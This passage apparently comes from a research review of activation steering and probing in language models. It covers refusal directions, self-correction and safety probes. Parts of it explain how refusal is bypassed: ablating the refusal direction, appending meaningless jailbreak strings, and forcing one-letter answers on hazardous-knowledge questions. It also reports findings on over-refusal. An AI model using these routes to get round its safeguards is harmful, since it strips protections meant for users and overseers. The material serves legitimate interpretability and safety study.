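Researchers compare the direction with random directions of equal length to check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, and several of its steering vectors did no better than 20 random ones. But equal length doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore adjusted each direction's strength until all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They studied a direction meant to make Alibaba's Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with users' mistakes. Random directions had on average 26.5% of its effect.

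Outperforming random directions is a weak test, because in thousands of dimensions random directions are almost perpendicular to the one being tested. Luo and colleagues found that directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the real one had 73% of its effect. Beating random directions therefore shows that a direction is roughly right, but a rather different one might work nearly as well.

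A harder test compares the direction with one computed from shuffled labels, where the researcher randomly swaps which member of each contrast pair counts as showing the behaviour. If the shuffled direction steers as well as the original, the effect probably comes from the kind of text in the pairs or from the method. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared steering directions for seven behaviours in four models with random and label-shuffled directions, and the real directions did substantially better. But shuffling can leave much of the original direction in place. If all the pairs differ along roughly the same line, reversing some of them at random still gives an average on that line. In Luo and colleagues' test, a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four of 320 had a larger effect than the real direction, and all four had cosines above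 0.8. If a direction fails to beat the shuffled ones, the result is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher also reports these cosines.

Reversing the direction should reverse the effect. If adding the direction and subtracting it have the same effect, the cause is probably general disruption. Luo and colleagues' direction passed this test, with an effect on their score of 4.2, compared with −3.9 for its exact opposite. The test also catches directions that have the wrong sign. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes vectors that detect a concept well but suppress it when added. Checking the sign on separate data before steering, and flipping the vector where necessary, improved results in 27 of 30 experiments.

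Researchers test a direction on new datasets to check whether it depends on some peculiarity of the original data. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used only affirmative sentences to find a direction for true statements in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on sentences with "not" in them, which means it nearly always ranked false sentences above true ones. On new data, Luo and colleagues' direction still shifted Qwen3-14B's preferences between answers, but not enough to make more of the answers right. They then wrote two versions of each of 64 questions, one with a user who was wrong and one with a user who was right, and tested two models, scoring each in two ways. Steering improved the response to the mistaken user in all four cases, but in three it also made the response to the correct user worse. This suggests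 a general tendency to contradict, which a test using only mistaken users would miss.

Choosing the best layer introduces a subtler error, because with enough layers, one will look good by luck. Vicidomini measured this by shuffling the labels 200 times and repeating the entire procedure each time, including the choice of layer. The shuffled runs had an average AUROC of 0.588, against 0.938 for the real labels. Chance and selection alone therefore raised the average score by 0.088 over the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

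Nested cross-validation prevents the bias that comes from choosing a layer and scoring it on the same data. Researchers set aside part of the data, choose the layer using only the rest, score it on the part they set aside, and repeat with a different part. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler version, choosing the layer on the training data alone. The bias can be small. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared ordinary and nested cross-validation for probes that detect right answers and found AUROC differences of 0.005 in one model and −0.026 in another.

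A steering strength that works on the data used to choose it may fail on new data. Raj fixed the layer and strength on one set of data and didn't change them afterwards. When steering was allowed to lower scores on tests of general ability by at most one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within that limit on new data.

The last control concerns the route from the steered layer to the output. An added vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the final activation of a steered run as

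final activation = activation at the steered layer + added vector + everything that later layers add

The added vector can raise the probability of a word without any further processing. If a correction direction were little more than the pattern that makes "Wait" likely, adding it would produce "Wait", and perhaps a correction after it, but researchers would learn nothing about what leads the model to correct itself.

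Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found a clear case of a direct push. They built directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then gave the letters new meanings and steered with the same directions. Steering mostly pushed the model towards the old letter rather than the one that now had the intended meaning. When A stood for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal", it even pushed the model slightly away from the intended meaning. The part of the direction that changes the letters' probabilities made up only 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of the effect. The problem appeared mainly in later layers, where the model has less processing left to do. On a different dataset of social judgements, steering followed the meaning instead, so researchers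 have to check each direction separately.

Other directions act through later layers. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examined how refusal vectors affect Gemma 2 2B's attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) and which words each head then makes more likely. An easy first test for a correction direction would be whether steered models also correct themselves in sentences that don't begin with "Wait".

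### Why detecting and steering are not enough

A concept can be readable from a direction that only correlates with whatever the model uses. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a series of directions from a probe-like one to the difference in means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection was. Good detection is therefore weak evidence that a direction can control the model's behaviour, let alone that the model uses it.

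Steering has a different weakness. A large push can move the activation to values it never takes in ordinary runs. Che and Li tested this with a published SAE latent that is more active when Gemma 2 2B processes text about an unfamiliar person or film. Steering along the latent's direction with the original, very large strength raised the share of questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. When they set the latent to a high value from its natural range, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The model responds to extreme values of the latent, but the latent's ordinary variation doesn't seem to drive the behaviour. The effect was much larger for a refusal direction. Setting the activation's component along that direction to its average for refused prompts raised the refusal rate by 29 percentage points. Jalal-Kamali's strongest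 push was about as long as a typical activation at that layer, so the same doubt applies to the rise to 86%. The ablation result is better evidence that the model relies on the direction.

Even when researchers swap in values that the model produces naturally, the result can depend on which way they swap them. Che and Li paired questions about familiar and unfamiliar subjects and patched the value along a difference-in-means direction both ways. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving familiar questions the unfamiliar value reproduced 89% of the normal gap in how often the model declined to answer. Giving unfamiliar questions the familiar value removed only 7% of the gap. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. The Llama result probably arises because several components carry the same information, so any one of them can trigger the behaviour and none is necessary. *Many Are My Names* (2026) argues against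 relying on ablation for this reason and favours steering in both directions.

Che and Li also ran a rescue test, which can detect that a model relies on the direction even when such backups hide it. They made an edit at an earlier layer that reduced the behaviour, then restored the direction's normal value at a later layer while leaving the edit in place. If the behaviour returns, the edit must have acted partly through the direction. In Llama, restoring the direction undid 26% of the edit's effect. In a much smaller model, a set of 147 latents for singular and plural subjects passed all three tests, with scores between 88% and 95%. This shows that the tests can give a clear positive result.

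Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, raised a more basic objection to using ablation to test whether the model needs the information that a direction carries. Suppose an activation records the same fact in its first and second entries, and a probe reads only the first. Ablating the probe's direction deletes the first entry but leaves the fact in the second. Performance collapses if later layers read the first entry and doesn't change if they read the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs the fact, because the ablation never removed it. Jiang found the same pattern in small networks that tracked bracket nesting or whether a count was odd or even. After each ablation, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy.

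Jiang instead uses iterative nullspace projection to remove every direction that a probe can find, and compares the damage with that from removing equally many random directions. On the odd-or-even task, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy above chance, against less than 3% for random directions. But the method removed all the linearly readable information in only 4 of 16 tests on the pretrained models, and it can't rule out information in a nonlinear form. The objection applies mainly to failed ablations, which are much harder to interpret than successful ones. If ablating a direction stops a behaviour and equivalent random ablations don't, the model's computation does depend on that direction, even if the same information exists elsewhere.

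These problems matter for safety probes, which monitor a model's activations for unwanted behaviour. An independent researcher has proposed a necessity check for them, to be repeated at each stage of a model's training. It has four steps:

1. Compute the difference in means, then a second version that leaves out the direction along which runs vary most within each group.
2. If the cosine between the two is at least 0.80, keep the first version. Otherwise use the second.
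3. Ablate the chosen direction at every token.
4. Accept it only if the behaviour falls by more than chance can explain. Otherwise, raise an alarm.

The second, corrected version is meant to remove confounds such as formality or length. In a Gemma 2 model, ablating the ordinary difference in means raised refusals by 3 percentage points, while ablating the corrected version lowered them by 17. The researcher tried the check on 22 cases involving refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families. It found a working direction in each of the 17 cases where one existed and flagged the other 5.

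The 22 cases mainly show that the cosine rule picks the right version, because the last step is itself an ablation test. The researcher also set the 0.80 threshold using the same cases. Any threshold between 0.55 and 0.92 would have given the same results, but the researcher has little confidence that the threshold will carry over to other behaviours. An alarm shows only that deleting this one direction no longer stops the behaviour. The model may still be using the information, since later layers may rebuild what the ablation removes.

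## Is refusal controlled by one direction?

Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction mediates refusal. That could mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, that no other direction can control it, or that a model has only one mechanism for refusing, whatever its reason. Later work supports the first of these claims, but it has also found many other directions that control refusal and several components underlying them.

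### The original evidence

The 13 chat models in the study had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from five families. Some developers trained their models to refuse using example responses, and others used preferences between responses, so the result doesn't depend on one training method.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction could cause refusals by adding each model's selected difference-in-means vector to its activations while it processed 100 harmless instructions. Models that normally answer such instructions began to refuse them. The refusal to list the benefits of yoga came from this test, in which Google's Gemma 7B replied that yoga poses can strain the body and that nobody should attempt them without guidance. This doesn't show that the model had come to represent yoga as dangerous, because a reply that begins with a refusal naturally continues with a plausible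 reason.

That removing the direction largely stopped refusals showed how thin the safety training of open models was.

Arditi and colleagues also studied the direction in a small Qwen model without steering. At the last token of the prompt, activations had a high cosine similarity with the direction when the request was harmful and a low one when it was harmless. The team then appended to harmful requests a meaningless string that was known to prevent refusals. The cosine similarity fell to about the level of harmless requests, and the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. Random strings of the same length did not have this effect. This evidence comes from only one string in one model, but it links the direction to refusals that happen without any intervention on the activations.

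The team named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and acknowledged that it might represent harm or danger, or nothing with a simple name. They also compared only harmful requests with harmless ones, though models decline requests for many other reasons.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that are incomplete, ambiguous, beyond the model's abilities (such as processing audio) or addressed to it as if it were human. The last comes from a test of over-refusal, the mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

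The team computed a direction for each kind from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were close, at 0.92, while those for over-refusal and incomplete requests were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions from separate samples of the same kind had average cosines above 0.95. Topic might explain some of them, because requests for hate speech and requests to transcribe a recording differ in subject as well as in the reason for refusing, and a difference in means reflects both.

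Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction and tested them on 100 requests they should refuse and 100 they should answer. At high strength, nearly every direction made the models refuse almost everything. Gemma's refusal rates were 92–100% for the first group and 93–100% for the second. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B's direction for incomplete requests, which made the model refuse only about half of each group.

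Similar refusal rates at high strength are weak evidence, because rates close to 100% can't differ much. At a moderate strength, the share of harmless requests that Gemma refused ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction. Much of this variation seems to arise because some directions need less strength to have the same effect. At a strength of 60, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse 100% of the requests it should decline and 66% of those it should answer. The direction for help with crimes had almost the same effect at half that strength (98% and 66%). The match isn't exact for every pair, but every direction eventually increased both kinds of refusal along curves of similar shape. Joad and colleagues therefore describe the directions as a single control.

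The wording of the refusals differed more. When someone asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied that it didn't understand. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it say that it was an AI, not a person, and steering along one of the safety directions made it call the theft illegal and immoral. The team had another model classify the reasons for refusing in 25 steered responses for each direction. With the treated-as-a-person direction, all of Gemma's refusals cited the limits of what an AI can do. But with the same direction in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, the most common reason was safety, so the link between direction and wording is much weaker outside Gemma.

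The ablation results are harder to reconcile with a single mechanism. Removing a direction computed from safety refusals had much less effect on the four kinds of refusal that don't concern safety. Gemma, which had refused every test request beforehand, still refused 34–45% of the requests of these kinds. The other two models refused 11–49%, but Joad and colleagues had chosen the requests by Gemma's refusals, so the figures for those two models have no baseline. A direction that combined all 11 kinds affected refusals of every kind, which suggests that they have something in common.

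### A shared core with different wording

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the common part. For each kind of refusal, they scored every latent by how much more often it was active on harmful requests the model refused than on harmless ones it answered. A latent that was active on 90% of the refused requests and 5% of the answered ones would score 0.85. Steering along the average direction of the ten highest-scoring latents also increased both warranted and unwarranted refusals. Steering with random latents had a much weaker and less regular effect.

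The high-scoring latents were largely the same for all kinds of refusal. In the middle one of the three Gemma layers the team examined, any two kinds shared between 767 and 977 of their top 1,000 latents. Two random sets of 1,000 from the dictionary of 16,384 would share about 61. The overlap may exaggerate the similarity, because a list of 1,000 probably includes many latents that barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones. The other high-scoring latents appeared for only one or a few kinds of refusal and matched particular subjects or styles, such as disclaimers about legal advice.

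Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a core of latents, to which each kind adds latents for its own style and subject. A simplified calculation shows how this could produce their other results. Let c be the shared core, s₁ the style of a safety refusal and s₂ the style of a refusal that cites the model's limits. Suppose all three are perpendicular and have length 1. Then

safety direction = c + s₁

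limits direction = c + s₂

The dot product of the two directions is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. Adding either direction raises the core by the same amount. If the core determines whether the model refuses, adding either one produces the same number of refusals, but with different wording.

The same arithmetic explains why some refusals survive ablation. Take a refusal that cites the model's limits, with the activation c + s₂. Removing the component along the safety direction gives

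(c + s₂) − ½(c + s₁) = ½c − ½s₁ + s₂

Half of the core remains, which may be enough to cause a refusal in some cases but not others. A real model has many more components, and they need not be perpendicular.

GPT-4 labelled each latent based on the requests that activated it most, and the labels depended on the dataset. It gave one latent a label about malware in a set of crime-related requests and a label about transcribing media in a set of requests beyond the model's abilities. The latent may represent something common to both sets, or the labels may describe the examples better than they describe the latent. The team also read activations only at the token just before the response, so they could have missed latents that are active at earlier tokens and represent the request itself.

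### Cones and independent directions

All of Joad's directions come from averages of ordinary activations. Wollschläger and colleagues, who trained refusal directions by gradient descent, looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They described these regions as cones. Take two perpendicular directions b₁ and b₂ that both control refusal. The cone consists of every direction of the form

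a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, with a₁ and a₂ not negative and not both zero

For example, 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ lies in the cone. The weights can't be negative because −b₁ would push the model away from refusal. A three-dimensional cone has three perpendicular edges, and so on. The team trained a cone by repeatedly sampling directions inside it and adjusting the edges until the sampled directions also controlled refusal.

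Wollschläger and colleagues found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as the cone gained dimensions, and Gemma 2 2B seemed to support only about four. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family supported more dimensions than smaller ones. The researchers suggest this is because the larger models' activations have more entries (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, against 1,536 in the smallest), which leaves more room for perpendicular directions.

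A cone shows that more than one direction can control refusal, but it doesn't show that there are several mechanisms. Two directions can be perpendicular at one layer and still act through the same later computation. Suppose an attention head in a later layer reads b₂ and adds b₁ to the residual stream. Removing b₂ before that layer would then also reduce b₁ after it. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence between the difference in means and a refusal direction they trained to be perpendicular to it. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

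They therefore set a stricter condition, called representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Even under this condition, they found several refusal directions in each model, though each new one had less effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together had more effect than ablating one, as one would expect if the directions acted on different parts of the process.

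This is good evidence that refusal can be influenced through more than one direction, but weaker evidence that the model uses all of them, because gradient descent may find directions that affect refusal only when researchers intervene on them. Specially optimised text did lower activations' values along one of the independent directions, so inputs can affect activations along it, but it is less clear whether ordinary requests do. All the directions were also trained towards the same example responses, which may have made them less distinct.

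### Why a model can register harm and still not refuse

Refusing a harmful request takes at least two steps. The model has to represent the request as harmful, and that representation has to lead to a refusal. As the first section described, Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness represented at the end of the user's request and refusal at the end of the whole prompt. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

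Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues distinguished them by asking the model whether a request could cause harm. When the request was to make a cake, only adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly".

The refusal direction's lack of effect on the cake request is ambiguous. "No" is also a word of refusal, so a push towards refusing would produce it whether or not the model judged the cake harmful. The request to make a bomb is more informative. The model normally answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". The direction probably promotes words that express refusal, even where they give the wrong answer, rather than making the model represent a bomb as harmless.

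If the two steps are separate, the second can fail when the first succeeds. The log-odds formula from the first section can illustrate this, with invented numbers:

log-odds of refusal = −4 + 2 × harmfulness + other influences

If the model represents a prompt's harmfulness as 3 and nothing else influences refusal, the log-odds of refusal are 2 and the model refuses 88% of the time. If something else in the prompt contributes −4, the log-odds fall to −2 and the model refuses 12% of the time, although it still represents the harmfulness as 3.

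Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Further training that made models accept harmful requests also had little effect on how they represented harmfulness. Models sometimes refused harmless requests even though they represented those requests as harmless.

The distinction between harmfulness and refusal may resolve an apparent conflict in earlier work. Arditi and colleagues found that a meaningless string suppressed their refusal direction, whereas Zou's group had reported that such strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both can be right if the string interferes with the step from representing harm to refusing. *HARC* (2026) also found separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before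 the model starts its response. It proposes further training to link the two, so that a representation of harm leads more reliably to a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. Joad's six safety directions fall between the two in consistency, with cosines from 0.51 to 0.92. Joad and colleagues computed them from harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so they probably mix harmfulness and refusal.

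### How a one-letter answer suppresses refusal

The format of the answer can also prevent a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models received each question both with its answer options and an instruction to reply with only a letter, and as an open question without the options. They almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even when they refused the open version most of the time. They also picked the right letter about equally often whether or not they refused the open version.

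The instruction to reply with a single letter caused most of the effect. Telling the model that it was answering a multiple-choice question had much less influence, and it made no difference whether the instruction came from the system prompt or the user.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations also differed between open and multiple-choice questions. For questions that the model usually refused in open form, the cosine with the refusal direction at layer 11 was 0.11–0.12 in open form and only 0.035–0.038 in multiple-choice form. The cosine was about 0.03 for harmless questions and about 0.34 for openly harmful requests. Epifantsev and colleagues also estimated which word the model would produce if it stopped at each layer. With open questions, the probability of a refusal's first word rose gradually from about layer 11. With multiple-choice questions, the probability of the right letter jumped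 between layers 15 and 18, and no refusal developed.

To test whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal, the team ablated the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the right letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal's first word rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

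Epifantsev and colleagues interpret this as competition between selecting an answer and refusing, but the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Probabilities add up to one, so anything that makes the answer letters less likely makes other words more likely, even if the refusal signal hasn't changed. The ablated heads were in layers 24 to 31, so they can't have caused the lower cosine at layer 11. The instruction therefore seems to act at least twice, first by keeping the refusal component low and later by making the letters more likely.

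The effect on activations was weak in Qwen3-8B, and ablating heads in that model did not bring refusals back. The study didn't measure harmfulness separately, so it can't show whether the models still represented the questions as dangerous. Comparing harmfulness at the end of the question in both formats would settle that. Either way, a high score on the multiple-choice test is evidence that a model has hazardous knowledge, but is little evidence of whether the model would refuse to share it in an ordinary conversation.

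### One control, several components

A single direction can largely control whether a model refuses, but more than one direction is involved in refusal inside the model. In every model that Arditi and colleagues tested, one vector was enough to cause refusals or largely prevent them, and most of Joad's 11 directions had similar effects when added. However, harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, some refusals remain after the safety direction is removed, and at least a few trained directions influence refusal independently of one another.

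A single direction can control refusal even if refusal has several components, because all of them affect whether the model starts to answer or starts to decline. A refusal rate measures only that choice. Researchers can distinguish the components by also examining the reason the model gives, its assessment of harm, or the effect of removing each component.

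## Why does a model correct a user's error but leave the same error in its own answer?

Models often correct an error in the user's message but not in their own reply, as with "1 + 1 = 3" in the first section. Tsui proposes that the activations at a sentence reflect whose turn it belongs to, which affects whether the model corrects it. Yang and Jia argue that a model doesn't correct its wrong answer when it represents that answer as right at that moment. Each explanation has a corresponding direction, and steering along it switches correction on.

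### Measuring the blind spot

Tsui's benchmark, Self-Correction Bench, has three sets of wrong answers. The simplest contains 286 trivial questions with answers such as "1 + 1 = 3". The next contains 1,313 school mathematics problems, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into each worked solution. The last contains 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models really made. Each mistake appears once in the user's message and once in the model's own reply. Another model then judges whether the tested model goes on to reach the right answer. The self-correction blind spot is

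blind spot = 1 − (correction rate in the model's reply) / (correction rate in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means that the model corrects the user's errors and its own equally often, and a blind spot of 1 means that it corrects only the user's. On the trivial questions, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 79.7% of errors in the user's message and 13.6% of those in its own reply, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.136 / 0.797 = 0.83.

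The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without first writing out long reasoning. Moving the errors from the user's message to the model's reply lowered the average correction rate from 91% to 50% on the trivial questions, from 88% to 18% on the school problems and from 62% to 20% on the harder ones. Models varied widely on the trivial questions, where Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the errors in its own reply and Qwen3-14B corrected less than 1%. Two closed Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

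The comparison rules out missing knowledge as the cause, but it doesn't show that the model fails to notice its own error. The model has to reply to a user's message, and can correct the user's error just by solving the problem from scratch, but it can end its own answer without reworking the problem.

The blind spot is also weak evidence of how often models miss errors in ordinary use. Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as the user's mistakes. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%, so treating their own output as the user's would have fixed only a small share of these mistakes. A model that makes a natural mistake often lacks the knowledge to avoid it, or would accept the same faulty reasoning in anyone's message. The blind spot formula is uninformative here because Tsui selected only uncorrected mistakes,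 which makes the correction rate in the models' own replies zero.

### The conversational-role direction

To find what differs inside the model, Tsui averaged the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's reply and once with it in the user's message. Tsui then subtracted the second average from the first, and calls this difference in means the conversational-role direction.

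From the middle layers onwards, directions from the three datasets resembled one another more than they would by chance. So the difference between how the model treats a user's error and its own doesn't depend much on what the error is about.

Activations in the model's own turn have higher values along this direction, so subtracting the direction should make the model treat its own error more like a user's. Tsui tried this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, at layer 13 and only at the last token of the error. The direction came from the school problems alone. The table gives the share of errors that the models corrected when the steering coefficient had a magnitude of 3. The last column gives the share they corrected without steering when the error was in the user's message.

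| Model and dataset | No steering | Role direction subtracted | Random direction | Role direction added | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trivial | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0% | 0% | 79.7% |
| Llama, school | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 0% | 65.2% |
| Llama, harder | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 18.1% |
| Qwen, trivial | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 64.3% | 68.2% |
| Qwen, school | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% | 89.5% |
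| Qwen, harder | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 57.6% |

Subtracting the role direction beat the random direction in every row except Qwen's trivial questions, where the model already corrected most of the errors it could. The direction came from only one of the datasets, so its success on the others is good evidence that it isn't specific to one kind of problem. But steering closed only part of the gap between the two conditions (the first and last columns). It closed 38% to 71% of the gap in Llama, and 15% to 18% in Qwen on the two datasets with room for improvement.

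The evidence that adding the direction reduces correction is weaker. Adding it stopped Llama from correcting any trivial errors, but so did adding the random direction, so general disruption could explain both results. On Llama's other two sets, the correction rates without steering were too low for a further fall to mean much. Qwen's rates fell slightly on the school and harder problems, but with a coefficient of 5, adding the direction instead raised its rate on the school problems from 19.0% to 27.6%.

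Steering more strongly in the intended direction also had mixed results. At a coefficient of 5, Qwen corrected 60.8% of the errors in the school problems, about twice as many as at 3, but Llama's rate on the trivial questions fell from 48.6% to 27.3%. Llama also sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if the text so far had come from the user. This is a malfunction, but it supports Tsui's interpretation of the direction, since a direction that represented only doubt or a readiness to correct would be unlikely to produce that marker.

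### Role, position or authorship?

Tsui's two conditions differ in the role marker before the error, and therefore also in the error's position in the conversation. An error in the user's message comes before the model's turn begins, whereas an error in the model's reply is part of a turn the model is still writing. The experiment can't separate the effect of the marker from the effect of the position. Tsui claims only that the direction concerns conversational role, not that the model recognises its own work.

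Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions, such as code changes, for correctness or risk. The models tended to rate an action more favourably when it appeared in one of their own turns than when it appeared in the user's message. Telling them who had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Where an action appears in the conversation therefore seems to matter more than any statement about who wrote it.

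The user asked for a rating in every case, so a preference for ending the reply can't explain this bias. But asking for a rating seems to remove most of the problem. When models rated their own code, the AUROC for telling working code from failing code was 0.99 when the code was in the user's message and 0.92 when it was in an earlier model turn. This drop is much smaller than the blind spot would suggest. Much of the blind spot may therefore come from models not starting to check their answers, and a smaller part from worse judgement once they do.

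Authorship has some effect. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was strongest when a model rated actions it had actually produced, and often vanished when another model had produced them. The tested model didn't write most of the errors Tsui used, so his role direction may not capture the effect of a model recognising its own output.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) supports the behavioural result. Models flagged more errors when the same claim appeared to come from an external source, and this helped more than telling them to distrust themselves. However, a probe on the final layer couldn't predict which individual errors a model would correct, so the internal mechanism lacks independent confirmation. This is not strong evidence against a role direction, because there were only 30 examples in each setting and the probe used a different layer from Tsui's.

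### Why "Wait" works

Adding the word "Wait" after the error is much simpler than steering, and it reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average across the 14 models. On the school problems, it raised the average correction rate from 18% to 80%, while "But" and "However" raised it to about 60%.

"Wait" could work by moving the activations towards the state they have in a user's message. Tsui tested this by measuring how far the word moved activations along the role direction at layer 13, in units of the steering coefficient. The averages were −0.09 in Llama and −0.01 in Qwen. Even a coefficient of −1 raised Llama's correction rate on the school problems only from 1.9% to 3.4%. The shift from "Wait" is therefore far too small to explain the word's effect, and Tsui concludes that there are at least two nearly independent routes to correction.

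The conclusion holds for layer 13, but adding "Wait" and steering could still influence the same later computation, as two perpendicular refusal directions can. Steering acts at the error, while "Wait" comes after the error and so can only affect activations at its own token and later ones.

Tsui suggests that "Wait" prompts correction through an association learned in pretraining, because in ordinary text the word often comes before a second look at something. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tested whether "Wait" prompts a revision even after a correct step. They inserted either "Wait," or the neutral word "Next," into solutions. In a Qwen2.5 model without chat training, which never wrote "wait" itself, a judge model counted revisions 36 percentage points more often after "Wait,". But the judge caught only 27% of the revisions that human experts identified.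 An automatic count of changed numbers showed no difference between the two words, but it also failed its accuracy check. The test therefore doesn't establish how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a correct step.

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found a small set of features in the activations before "wait" that raise or lower the word's probability. Many of these features also affect how the reasoning continues.

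### Does training data cause the blind spot?

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to train chat models. In five common collections, the median response contains no word like "Wait" or "However". In two large collections of reasoning written by models, the median response contains 30 and 170 such words. Those responses are also much longer, which accounts for some of the difference, but the chat collections still include very few examples of a writer correcting an error halfway through.

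To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average. Part of that drop came from a smaller denominator, because the model became worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the datasets. On the trivial questions, for example, that rate fell from 79.7% to 67.8%. But most of the drop came from the model correcting more errors in its own reply. That rate rose from 13.6% to 61.9% on the trivial questions, from 1.9% to 36.3% on the school problems and from 2.0% to 23.2% on the harder ones. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics.

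The experiment shows that such data can reduce the blind spot, but not that a lack of such data caused it. Comparing models at different stages of training helps to identify the cause. Kou and colleagues counted how often models at different stages wrote "wait". Of 14 models that almost never used the word before training on written reasoning, 13 adopted it. In another 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, directly to models that lacked the word. Only one of those models began to use it, although accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points.

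This supports Tsui's view that models get the vocabulary of correction from text. It also shows that a model can become much better at mathematics without that vocabulary. However, Kou and colleagues measured use of the word "wait", and a model can correct itself without writing it.

In at least one model, "wait" appears more often after errors. When Kou and colleagues inserted an arithmetic mistake into a solution by OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, "wait" appeared within two sentences in 47% of cases, compared with 20% after correct steps. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 74% and 25%. OLMo-3 had been trained on written reasoning before that stage, and reinforcement learning amplified an existing tendency.

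### When the model represents its wrong answer as right

Yang and Jia tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on wrong answers the models had produced themselves, which avoids one weakness of inserted errors. Some questions asked for a politician born in a particular city, and one wrong answer was Hillary Clinton for New York City. Others asked for a child of a named parent. Yang and Jia put each wrong answer back into the reply of the model that had produced it and let the model continue. The models retracted at most 26% of these answers, and in one case only 1.5%. So even when the error is natural and the model has the relevant knowledge, it usually does not retract the answer.

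Yang and Jia trained the probe that predicted these retractions on 2,400 questions and answers from other datasets. They computed the steering direction from the same data, by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones, and applied it only at the last token of the answer.

The direction called "belief" could partly represent how implausible an answer is, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong answers in the training data. Yang and Jia did check whether the model's uncertainty could explain the result, but it predicted retraction much less well than the probe did.

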